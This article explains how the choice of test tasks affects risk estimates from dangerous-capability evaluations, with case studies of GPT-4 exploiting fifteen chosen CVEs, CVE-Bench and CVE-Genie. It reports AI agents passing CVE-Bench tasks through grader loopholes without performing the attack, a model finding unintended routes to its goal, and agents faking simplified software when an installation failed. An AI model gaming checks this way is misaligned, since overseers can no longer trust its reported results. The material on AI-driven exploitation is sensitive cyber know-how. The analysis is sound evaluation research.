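# Choosing Test Tasks for AI Risk Estimates: Hand-Picked, Random and Date-Bounded Samples

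## How the choice of test tasks shapes a risk estimate

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone acquire a weapon. The evaluator gives the system tasks, grades its attempts and usually reports a success rate, the share of tasks the system completed. This rate depends on both how capable the system is and how the evaluator chose the tasks, so two careful teams testing the same system can publish very different rates just because they chose different tasks.

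Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the case for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, and distinguished a model's capability from its propensity, meaning its inclination to use the capability harmfully. They proposed that the results inform decisions about whether to train a model further, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders about it and how tightly to secure it. Developers run many of the tests themselves, and outside researchers and auditors run others. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, says that much of the resulting evidence covers one vendor or one capability, so nobody can combine it into a single profile.

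The people who act on test results are often not the people who produced them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release and a policymaker deciding whether it needs stricter access controls. Companies still make most of these decisions under their own rules. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, many had published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions had begun to formalise risk management requirements.

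Such decisions often depend on a capability threshold, a level of performance that the decision maker has agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. In Gekker and colleagues' worked example, an AI system reaches the threshold if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and does damage. If a different choice of tasks moves the measured rate from 8% to 12%, the decision is reversed even though the system has not changed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly makes thresholds conditional on rigorous testing, including enough relevant scenarios to sample the range of key scenarios.

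### Populations, frames and three selection rules

The target population is all the real tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the software flaws an attacker could use this year. Nobody has a list of all those flaws, so the evaluator draws test tasks from a list that does exist, called the sampling frame, such as a public vulnerability database. The frame already differs from the population, because a public database holds only the flaws that somebody has found and reported.

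From the frame, or from no frame at all, the evaluator can choose in three ways:

- In a curated selection, the evaluator picks tasks one by one, by judgment.
- In a random sample, chance picks them from the frame, and each task has a known probability of selection.
- A time-windowed sample consists of all tasks that entered the frame between two stated dates, or of a random draw from them.

A hypothetical example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a register lists 200 flaws published in one year, 80 in small web applications and 120 in large commercial systems. A model can exploit 52 of the web flaws and 8 of the commercial ones. Its success rate on the whole register is therefore 60 out of 200, or 30%, but the three evaluators who test it do not know that.

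| How the evaluator chose | Web applications | Large systems | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated: ten well-documented flaws | 9 | 1 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Random: twenty flaws drawn by lot | 7 | 13 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Time window: every flaw published in April | 6 | 24 | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Whole register | 80 | 120 | 60 of 200 | 30% |

All three rates are counted correctly. The curated set gives a high rate because well-documented flaws are mostly in small web applications, where this model is strong. The random sample's rate is off from the true figure by five points through chance. Another draw would be off by a different amount, and the errors would average out to zero over many draws. The April rate is exact for April but a poor guide to the rest of the year, because one large vendor happened to publish a batch of fixes that month.

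A random sample can give some tasks a higher chance of selection than others. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, require only that each unit's probability of selection be known and above zero, because the evaluator can then weight each result by the inverse of that probability. Suppose the evaluator draws 10 of the 80 web flaws (a chance of one in eight) and 30 of the 120 others (one in four), and the model solves 6 of the web flaws and 2 of the others. The raw rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Counting each web success eight times and each other success four times gives 56 out of 200, or 28%, which is close to the true rate. The curated set can't be corrected this way, because nobody can say how likely a person was to pick a given flaw.

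### Can it, how often, and with what harm?

Much confusion about these rates comes from using one number to answer three separate questions.

A single success shows that a model can do a task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. Curated selection works well for this purpose, and may even be the best rule, because the evaluator can look for the tasks most likely to bring out the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of vulnerability. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Task selection played no part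 in the increase, so a gap between two published rates is not by itself evidence that somebody chose the tasks badly.

When estimating how often a model succeeds, the way the test tasks were selected determines which tasks the estimate covers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard test will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. A success rate on hand-picked tasks supports no estimate for other tasks. A random sample supports an estimate for the whole set of tasks from which it was drawn. Testing every task from a given period gives the success rate for that period, but applying that rate to next year requires assuming that next year's tasks will be similar.

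No rule for selecting test tasks can show how much harm a system would cause. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of such testing, leaves harm out for clarity. Estimating damage from a success rate requires knowing who would use the system, how many targets run the vulnerable software, how quickly they repair it and what attackers could already do without AI. Gekker and colleagues distinguish the direct risk from a system (absolute risk), the increase over what other technology already allows (marginal risk) and the risk left if the safeguards hold (residual risk). They write that whether a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. A low average can also hide the rare success that matters most, and Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that standard test suites often contain no rare,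 high-consequence events.

### How far chance alone can move a rate

Even a perfectly fair draw leaves uncertainty, and the usual way to express it is a confidence interval. If the model solves a share p of n randomly drawn tasks, the simplest 95% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The square root is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual results (each 1 or 0) divided by √n. For the random sample above, with p = 0.25 and n = 20, the interval runs from 6% to 44%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in roughly 95 of 100 repeated draws. They shrink slowly as the sample grows. For a true rate near 30%, an evaluator needs about 320 tasks to get a margin of five points either way, far more than most tests of this kind contain.

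The formula is inaccurate for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. A model that fails all 20 tasks gets an interval from 0% to 0%, even though a model with a true rate of 14% would fail 20 random tasks about one time in twenty. Statisticians have better formulas for these cases, such as the Wilson interval, which gives 11% to 47% for the 5 successes in 20.

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the score on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula's 95% interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty when the set is fixed, but it is valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a test even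 when there is too little evidence to tell them apart on the wider population. Applying the interval to that population assumes that the test questions resemble a random draw from it. If someone picked them for a reason connected with the outcome, the formula still produces an interval, but its 95% confidence level is no longer meaningful.

### Errors in both directions

Cherry-picking means choosing tasks, deliberately or not, in a way that raises or lowers the result. Deliberate cherry-picking is probably the lesser problem. Ordinary practical constraints also bias the result without anyone intending it.

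Attrition, the loss of tasks between the sampling frame and the test, can push the measured success rate up. To turn a published flaw into a test task, the evaluator has to get the old software running with the flaw intact. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, needed 5 to 24 hours of skilled work for each task. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, explain that almost all flaws in closed-source software drop out, along with many open-source ones because their descriptions are too vague or their supporting components are unspecified. The remaining tasks tend to involve small, open-source, well-documented software. If such software is also easier to attack, the measured rate exceeds the true one. But it may not be easier to attack, since a flaw that is tedious to set up can be simple to exploit.

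Other constraints push the success rate down. A test that every model passes can no longer be used to compare models, so its builders have good reason to discard tasks that current models solve and keep those they fail. The remaining tasks are useful for tracking progress, but the success rate on them understates what the models can do on ordinary tasks. Something similar happens with deployed systems when, as Kawano and colleagues describe, an interaction reaches a human reviewer because somebody complained about it or flagged it.

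A little algebra gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true rate, and let a task that the model can solve be r times as likely to enter the test as one that it cannot. The expected rate in a large test is then about

rp / (rp + 1 − p).

If the true rate is 30%, making solvable tasks twice as likely to be selected (r = 2) produces a measured rate of 46%, and making them half as likely (r = ½) produces 18%. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, so a larger test selected in the same way is wrong by the same amount. In the invented register, an evaluator who tested all 80 web flaws and nothing else would find 52 successes, a rate of 65%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 75%. That interval is much narrower than the one from the random sample of 20, but it excludes the true rate of 30%, which the random sample's interval includes.

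Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real data. They took a collection of conversations with language models in which users had graded every response, so the true average was known. They then drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, and analysed them as if the draw had been fair. The estimates remained biased as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. They quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The same mechanism applies to tests of hacking ability, although the size of the bias does not carry over because their data are satisfaction scores.

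Some methods use older models' results to choose a small subset of questions, then predict the full score from that subset. These methods may not help with the new, more capable models that risk evaluators care about. Kawano and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that none of the methods consistently beat a random subset when the model under test was more accurate than the models used to make the prediction.

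### What a date window settles

Computer security offers unusually good sampling frames because the field keeps dated public records. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with an identifier and a publication date. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) collects these entries and adds information such as severity scores. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, the database's guide for programmers, puts the total at 329,782 records and explains how anyone can request all those published between two dates or with a given severity rating.

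An evaluator who commits to a date window gives up the choice of individual tasks. Every flaw published between the two dates is included unless a filter excludes it, even if it is hard to set up or weakens the evaluator's argument. The evaluator still chooses the dates and the filters. For example, Zhu and colleagues started from a six-week window in 2024 and kept only critical-severity flaws that they could reproduce, in free and open-source web applications that did not depend on one platform. Each filter narrows the population to which the measured rate applies, so a result from this set applies to critical flaws in open-source web applications and is weak evidence about flaws in phones or industrial controllers.

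A team can also cherry-pick the dates. If it tries five windows and publishes the one with the most striking rate, it is still hand-picking tasks, but in groups rather than one at a time. Fixing the dates before the first run prevents this. If the window also opens after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, the model cannot have memorised the published descriptions and solutions.

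The strongest argument for a date window is that a sceptical outsider can check it. Anyone who has the dates and filters can query the database, rebuild the list and see which entries are missing from the test, whereas a curated set has no list to rebuild. Outsiders can reapply a filter such as "open-source web application" using public information, but they have to trust the evaluator on "could not reproduce" unless the team publishes a log of what it tried. Severity scores may also be added after publication, so a query for critical flaws can return a different list in June than it did in May. An evaluator who wants others to repeat the query therefore has to record the date it was run.

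Even with a fixed task list, two features of a test can change the success rate a lot, and their effects are easy to mistake for those of task selection. One is how much information the model is given at the start. In the one-day setting, it receives a description of the vulnerability, like an attacker who reads the public record before the victim has installed the patch. In the zero-day setting, it receives no description and has to find the flaw before exploiting it.

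The number of tries also affects the measured success rate. Success at k attempts is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k tries. It rises or stays the same as k grows, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. A model with a 40% single-attempt success rate would reach 92% at five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵) if it had a 40% chance on every task at every attempt, but would stay at 40% if it always solved the same four tasks in ten and never solved the other six. The often-quoted 87% that Fang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is a five-attempt figure from the one-day setting, and the success rate over all individual runs was 40%. Which figure suits a risk estimate depends on whether a real attacker could try again unnoticed.

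### How benchmark builders choose in practice

Few published tests of language models select their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. It examined their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its builders claim it measures. Twenty-nine experts coded the benchmarks on questions that included how the builders had chosen the tasks.

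The review found that 27.0% of benchmarks used convenience sampling, in which the builders take whatever data are easily available. That figure may be too low. According to the review's results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling exclusively and *another* 27.0% used it in part, which would make 39.3% altogether. Random or stratified sampling, which draws at random from the whole set or from each of several predefined groups, appeared in 17.1%, and only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. The most common approach was targeted sampling, used in 55.2%, where the builders define a space of tasks and pick items within it strategically. Criterion sampling, which keeps every item that meets stated rules and so includes filtered date windows, appeared in 46.2%. The categories overlap because many benchmarks mix methods.

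Bean and colleagues give an example of how choosing convenient tasks can unintentionally bias a test in the models' favor. Some mathematics tests reuse questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers, which language models struggle with.

These percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general, and dangerous capability evaluations may do better or worse. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including many dangerous capability evaluations. The coding also involved judgment. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, the gap between targeted and random sampling is probably too wide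 to be an artefact of coding. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them a reader cannot tell how much of a difference between two models is due to chance.

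## GPT-4 on fifteen chosen vulnerabilities, and CVE-Bench's six-week window

Two studies from one research group at the University of Illinois reached very different estimates of how well language models could attack real software. In April 2024 the group reported that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities. In 2025 it published CVE-Bench, a set of 40 vulnerabilities, and the best system it tested exploited 25% of them in the comparable setting. The researchers had picked the 15 one by one, but drew the 40 from all those published in a six-week window.

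Newer models have overtaken both results, so the two studies are now mainly of historical interest. They are an early case in which the measured rate fell by 62 percentage points when the selection rule changed. But the group also changed the model, the software around it and the grading, and some of those changes may have mattered as much as the choice of tasks.

### Fifteen reproducible vulnerabilities

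Earlier tests of AI hacking had mostly used toy websites and capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Fang and colleagues wanted real vulnerabilities. They discarded those they could not recreate safely on their own machines, which left 14 from the CVE catalogue. They added a fifteenth, ACIDRain, from a 2017 academic paper because of its complexity and severity. Attackers had used a form of it to do $50 million of damage to a cryptocurrency exchange.

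Fang and colleagues did not draw the vulnerabilities at random or from a set date range. They date from 2017 to 18 March 2024, and two of the tasks come from a single CVE entry. Most are flaws in websites, but some are in Python packages or in software for managing containers, the isolated compartments in which many programs run. The paper does not report how many candidates were considered or how many could not be reproduced, so nobody can work out how likely a given open-source vulnerability was to be included.

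Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and only two of the 15 vulnerabilities have a score in the critical band.

| Severity rating | Vulnerabilities | Exploited by GPT-4 within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0 to 10) | 2 | 1 |
| High (7.0 to 8.9) | 6 | 6 |
| Medium (4.0 to 6.9) | 5 | 4 |
| No rating | 2 | 2 |
| All | 15 | 13 |

The researchers wrote an agent, a program that lets a language model issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. It took only 91 lines of code and gave the model a web browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search. The researchers judged by hand whether each attempt had worked. With the CVE description, GPT-4 succeeded at least once in five attempts on 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (86.7%). Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, succeeded on none.

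Only 40% of GPT-4's attempts succeeded. If every vulnerability had the same 40% chance of being exploited on each attempt, GPT-4 would have exploited about 14 of the 15 at least once. It exploited 13, which suggests that its successes were spread over most of the set.

The paper's cost estimate uses the same 40% success rate. An average run cost $3.52, which Fang and colleagues divided by that rate to get $8.80 per working exploit. They assumed a human expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper. This conclusion depends on the choice of vulnerabilities. On a set where fewer than 14% of attempts succeeded, the agent would have cost more than $25 per exploit, although an expert would probably also have taken longer on harder vulnerabilities.

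GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities were published after that. GPT-4 exploited nine of these 11 (82%) and all four of the older ones. The sample is too small to show whether the older ones were easier, but the nine successes make it unlikely that GPT-4 was just repeating exploits from its training data. Two of the 11 do have CVE numbers from 2023, so somebody knew about them before their entries appeared in 2024, and some discussion of them could have been online before the cutoff.

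When Fang and colleagues then removed the description, GPT-4's success rate with five attempts fell to 1 in 15, or 7%. They concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder for the agent than exploiting it, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If the description had only told the agent where to look, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of the five, in line with its success rate when it had the description. The search may have used up too much of the text the model could process at once, a limit that Fang and colleagues also suspected was holding the agent back, or the description may have helped in some other way.

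### Public exploits within reach of a search

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, proposed such a way. He found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them only a few lines long. The official database entry for each of the 11 links to the exploit, and the agent could search the web. In Rohlf's view, GPT-4 had probably looked up existing exploits and adapted them, which is useful automation but not evidence that a model can work out an attack from a description. (His 11 are not necessarily the 11 that came after the training cutoff.)

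This would explain why the description mattered so much. It lets an agent search for the vulnerability by name, which the agent cannot do when it has only a website to go on.

Rohlf also objected to how the researchers had chosen the vulnerabilities. Thousands of new CVEs appear every year, so 15 is a tiny subset, and he suspected that the requirement to reproduce each one caused the problem. He does not explain why, but a likely reason is that vulnerabilities are easiest to reproduce when a clear write-up and working exploit code have been published. The same material helps an agent that can search for it, so the researchers' filter may have favoured vulnerabilities that their agent could look up.

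The way the tasks were chosen is a bigger problem than their small number. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of 15, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%, so it is very unlikely that the true success rate was low and GPT-4 did this well by chance.

Rohlf's evidence has gaps too. In his one test, he gave GPT-4 only a vulnerability's description, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. He does not mention using an agent, which might have found the detail by exploring the target. GPT-4 exploited 13 vulnerabilities and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on vulnerabilities with no public exploit that he could find. The agent also failed in 60% of its attempts, which suggests that getting a published exploit to work took some effort.

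Reading the agent's logs could have settled the dispute, but the researchers did not publish them. OpenAI had asked them not to release their prompts publicly, and they offered the prompts only on request. Rohlf thought this secrecy mostly hurt defenders, because attackers probably had similar tools already.

Some of Rohlf's remarks suggest that GPT-4's 87% score was too low for this set. Fang and colleagues blamed one of its two failures on a description written in Chinese, but Rohlf found that GPT-4 could explain the same text in detail. The agent failed the other task because it could not operate the website's menus, a problem Rohlf thought a better browser tool would fix.

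How much the public exploits matter depends on what the estimate is for. A test of the absolute risk to unpatched servers should allow web search, because real attackers can search the web and a copied attack is as dangerous as an invented one. For these 11 vulnerabilities, the agent probably adds little to what attackers could already do, since anyone could have found the same few lines of code. For vulnerabilities without a public exploit, the 87% success rate is close to useless as an estimate.

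The title of the paper claims only that agents *can* exploit such vulnerabilities, and the 15 successfully support that much.

### Everything published in six weeks

Zhu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 study, built CVE-Bench for broader coverage than earlier tests, including their own group's. They started with all CVEs published from 1 May to 14 June 2024 and kept the critical ones (a severity score of at least 9.0) that they could reproduce in free, open-source, platform-independent web applications.

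The team could still include only vulnerabilities it could reproduce, but it put more work into reproducing them. When nobody had published an exploit, the researchers built one from the description and the vendor's patch. This should have made inclusion in the test depend less on having a public exploit, although vulnerabilities with one were surely still easier to include.

The benchmark has 40 tasks. Zhu and colleagues say they matched the scale of Cybench, an earlier set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. They do not say whether exactly 40 vulnerabilities met the conditions or whether they stopped at 40. If they stopped early, someone decided which candidates to leave out, and the set is partly hand-picked. They also do not report how many vulnerabilities they failed to reproduce, which readers would need to know to bound the rate for the whole window.

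The tasks on CVE-Bench's published list cluster by date and by software. Nineteen of the 40 vulnerabilities were published on three days. Eleven are in the website software WordPress or its plugins, and three are in one AI application, LoLLMs. Five of the seven published on 6 June are in AI tools. A different six-week window would have produced a different mix. Vulnerabilities in the same software also tend to resemble each other, so the 40 tasks provide less information than 40 unrelated ones would.

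The 11 newest vulnerabilities in the 2024 set were all published between 31 January and 18 March 2024, in effect an unplanned window about as long as CVE-Bench's. The sets differ more in how they selected vulnerabilities from their windows. CVE-Bench applied stated conditions, most of which an outsider can check, but there is no way to tell why the 2024 set included those 11 and not other open-source vulnerabilities from the same weeks.

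In each CVE-Bench task, the agent gets the address of a vulnerable application and a list of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. It succeeds if it achieves any one of them, and a program running alongside the application checks the result. In the one-day setting, the agent also gets the official description of the vulnerability.

Zhu and colleagues tested three agents, all running a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Cy-Agent was the standard agent for Cybench. T-Agent was a team of specialised agents under a supervisor and had access to an existing tool for finding database flaws. AutoGPT was a general-purpose agent. Each agent had five attempts at each task and at most 30 steps per attempt.

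The CVE-Bench paper reports its main result inconsistently. The introduction gives the best agents' success rate as 13% of the vulnerabilities in the one-day setting, but the results section, the caption of the main chart and the conclusion all give 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. The results section of the latest version is more reliable because it presents the measurements themselves, and the 13% in the introduction is probably left over from an earlier draft.

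Some doubt remains, because one remark in the results section does not fit that section's own numbers. Zhu and colleagues write that AutoGPT had the highest success rate at five attempts and did better without the description than with it. But if the highest rate without a description was 13%, AutoGPT's rate with one was below 13%, and some other agent must have reached 25%. If the introduction were right after all, the one-day gap between the two studies would be even wider, at 87% against 13%.

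### The gap with and without a description

The headline success rates in the two abstracts, 87% and 13%, come from different settings. The 87% is for an agent that was given the vulnerability description, while the 13%, according to that paper's results section, is for agents that were not. The comparison changes when the settings match. All the rates below are for success within five attempts.

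| Setting | Fifteen chosen vulnerabilities (GPT-4) | CVE-Bench (best GPT-4o agent) |
|---|---|---|
| With description | 13 of 15, 87% (60% to 98%) | 10 of 40, 25% (13% to 41%) |
| Without description | 1 of 15, 7% (0% to 32%) | 5 of 40, 13% (4% to 27%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated with an exact method that works for small samples. They account for chance variation but not for selection bias.

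With the description, the rate for the chosen vulnerabilities is 62 points higher than for CVE-Bench, and the intervals do not overlap. If both sets were random draws from populations with the same true rate, a gap this large would turn up roughly one time in ten thousand. Without the description, the chosen vulnerabilities have the lower rate, but if the true rates were equal, chance would favour CVE-Bench by at least this much nearly half the time.

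The zero-day tests also counted success differently. Fang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent exploited the particular vulnerability they were testing. In CVE-Bench, any route to one of the eight goals counted, even through a flaw that the researchers had not meant to test. Zhu and colleagues found that AutoGPT, when given no description of the vulnerability, sometimes exploited an easier one instead, and they attribute its better results in the zero-day setting to this. Under Fang and colleagues' rule, CVE-Bench's 13% might have been lower, and the reversal might have disappeared.

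### How much of the gap selection can explain

The formula for selection bias, rp / (rp + 1 − p), shows how strong the selection would have had to be. If the true rate with a description was 25% and selection alone raised it to 87%, a vulnerability the agent could exploit must have been about 20 times as likely to enter the 2024 set as one it could not. That would be extreme for researchers who were not trying to pick easy targets. But both rates are uncertain, and at the closest ends of their intervals (41% and 60%) the factor need only be about two, which a preference for well-documented software could easily produce.

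Selection did not act alone, however. The studies differed in at least five other ways.

| | 2024 study | CVE-Bench | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Narrows it |
| Agent | One, with no stated limit on steps | Three, with at most 30 steps | Widens it |
| Web search | Yes | Not mentioned | Widens it |
| Severity | 2 of 15 critical | All critical | Unclear |
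| Grading | By hand | Automatic, with loopholes | Narrows it |

It is unclear whether more severe vulnerabilities are harder to exploit. The severity score depends partly on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, so a filter for critical vulnerabilities might even favour easy ones. The 2024 results don't settle this, since only two of those vulnerabilities were critical and GPT-4 exploited one of them.

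The choice of agent can change the success rate greatly. CVE-Bench's introduction reports a rate of 2.5% for Cy-Agent in the one-day setting, while the best agent reached 25% with the same model and tasks. The 2.5% comes from the same passage as the doubtful 13%, but the results section confirms that Cy-Agent did much worse than the others. The limit of 30 steps may also have lowered the rate. Three of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4 exploited in 2024 took it more than 30 actions on average. If such a limit had turned all three into failures, its rate would have dropped from 87% to 67%. This estimate is rough because a step in CVE-Bench is not quite the same as an action in the earlier study, but it suggests that the limit explains only a minor part of the gap.

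Web search is probably more important. The best evidence is that GPT-4 did better on the 15 vulnerabilities only when it was given a description, as Rohlf's explanation predicts. If the vulnerabilities had simply been easier, it should have done better without a description too. This evidence is weak, because one success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 32%, and CVE-Bench's looser rule for success makes the results harder to compare.

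If Rohlf is right, the 62-point gap can't sensibly be divided between selection and web search, because choosing vulnerabilities with public exploits helps an agent only if it can search the web, and search helps much less when nobody has published an exploit. Selection and search together most plausibly produced a large part of the gap, and the weaker agents in CVE-Bench much of the rest. The fall from 87% to 25% is therefore not a measure of cherry-picking.

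Neither study ran the same agent on both sets of tasks, a direct test that would have changed only the tasks and their grading. At the 2024 price of $3.52 per run, five attempts at each of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks would have cost only about $700.

### Corrected grading and later scores

After CVE-Bench was published, some agents were found to have passed tasks without carrying out the attack. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main grading flaws and their repair. In three tasks, the agent was supposed to make the application contact a specific outside server, but the grader checked only that something had contacted it. Agents based on GPT-4o contacted the server themselves, and consistently passed one fairly complex task this way. In nine other tasks, the grader looked for a particular command in the database's log and counted it as a success even if the database had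 never run it.

The new version closes both loopholes. It also fixes two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. Altogether, the corrections affect up to 15 of the 40 tasks. The team changed the three LoLLMs tasks because they used the same version of the same application, which could have let an agent solve all three at once.

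According to Zhu and colleagues, repairing the three tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and repairing the nine tasks lowered them by up to 32.5%. They do not say whether these are percentage points. Nine tasks are 22.5% of the benchmark, so stricter grading of those nine cannot have lowered the rate on all 40 by 32.5 points. The figure may be a relative fall, or a fall in some smaller group of tasks, so it cannot be used to correct the original results precisely. For example, a relative fall of 32.5% would turn the 25% in the one-day setting into about 17%, which is still within the interval for chance alone. The correction widens the gap with the 2024 study, so loose grading in CVE-Bench cannot have caused that gap.

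The newest published scores are far higher, and they come from the old version of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report for a model from February 2026, lists a success rate of 90% for that model and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. These single-attempt rates are averaged over three runs, and the models received neither a description of the vulnerability nor the application's source code. The best GPT-4o agent had reached 13% in the zero-day setting with five attempts per task.

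OpenAI released three more sets of results that spring, but the text of the reports ranks the models without giving their rates. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, from March, places its model below GPT-5.3-Codex. *GPT-5.5*, from April, places its model slightly above all earlier ones, and *GPT-5.5 Instant*, from May, places the faster version between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5.

Task selection can explain very little of the rise from 13% to 90%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had technical trouble moving the rest to its own systems, but even if GPT-5.3-Codex had failed the other six, its rate would have been about 76%. Most of the increase must come from better models and agents, though exposure to the tasks in training and flaws in the grader may also have contributed. The tasks had been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. A date window protects against this only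 until models train on later data. OpenAI also used version 1.0 and does not mention repairing the grader in its reports. A more capable model may well be better at finding loopholes, and in another of OpenAI's tests GPT-5.3-Codex did find unintended ways to reach its goal. Other researchers have moved on to corrected versions. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper about hacking agents that revise their own instructions, uses version 2.1.

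OpenAI used these scores in a decision about risk. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that brings extra safeguards, and used CVE-Bench to measure whether a model can attack consistently. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for that level. But the two models were only three points apart on CVE-Bench, or about three runs out of 102. The six missing tasks would have added 18 runs, enough to erase or reverse the difference. OpenAI does not publish the threshold, and the decision did not rest on CVE-Bench alone, since the new model also solved 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Still, when two models score this closely, omitting a few tasks could determine whether each one reaches a threshold.

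OpenAI's experts considered the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward, and the company calls it a limited measure of overall risk because it covers only web applications. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench than its predecessors, which had already reached 90%. However, when OpenAI tested it on widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, it found promising flaws but produced no complete, working exploit of critical severity.

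## CVE-Genie: what is lost between the list and the test

CVE-Bench does not report how many vulnerabilities its builders failed to rebuild, so nobody can tell how closely its 40 tasks resemble the other vulnerabilities from the same six-week window. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) built CVE-Genie, a system that does the rebuilding automatically, and counted its failures. They ran it on 841 CVEs published in 2024 and 2025. It rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a checked exploit for 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

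CVE-Genie starts from a CVE number and works in four stages. It downloads the vulnerable version of the source code, along with the patch and any published advisories. Language-model agents then install the software on a fresh virtual machine, write an exploit (or adapt a published one), and write a program that checks whether the exploit had the effect described in the CVE entry. After each of these last three stages, a critic agent reads the log and can reject the result. The critics matter because agents sometimes took shortcuts, such as building a simplified imitation of the software when an installation failed. Of 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably, it reproduced only 8 without critics, and a single agent working alone reproduced none.

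CVE-Genie's successful trial runs took 18 minutes on average. People need far longer to reproduce a vulnerability. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project that took more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368, or about ten hours each. Even at five hours each, the fastest pace for CVE-Bench, one person working full time would need more than two years for 841. Ullah and colleagues capped each CVE-Genie run at $5 and 45 minutes and allowed three runs per CVE, so the whole experiment cost at most about $13,000.

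At that price, an evaluator can attempt every entry in a window instead of deciding which ones are worth a day's work. Tests can also be much larger, which makes the results more precise. For a success rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way with 428 tasks, compared with 13 points with 40. When a new model comes out, the evaluator can build a new set from CVEs published after the model's training cutoff.

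### From 40,000 entries to 428

Ullah and colleagues' window ran from June 2024 to May 2025. They do not say how many CVEs appeared in it, but *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 for 2024, and Ullah and colleagues give a similar figure for 2025.

| Stage | CVEs left | Lost | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs in the window | About 40,000 | | |
| Source code available | 841 | About 39,000 | No public source code found |
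| Exploit reproduced and checked | 428 | 413 | 198 ran out of money or time, 7 needed an unsupported system, 208 not itemised |

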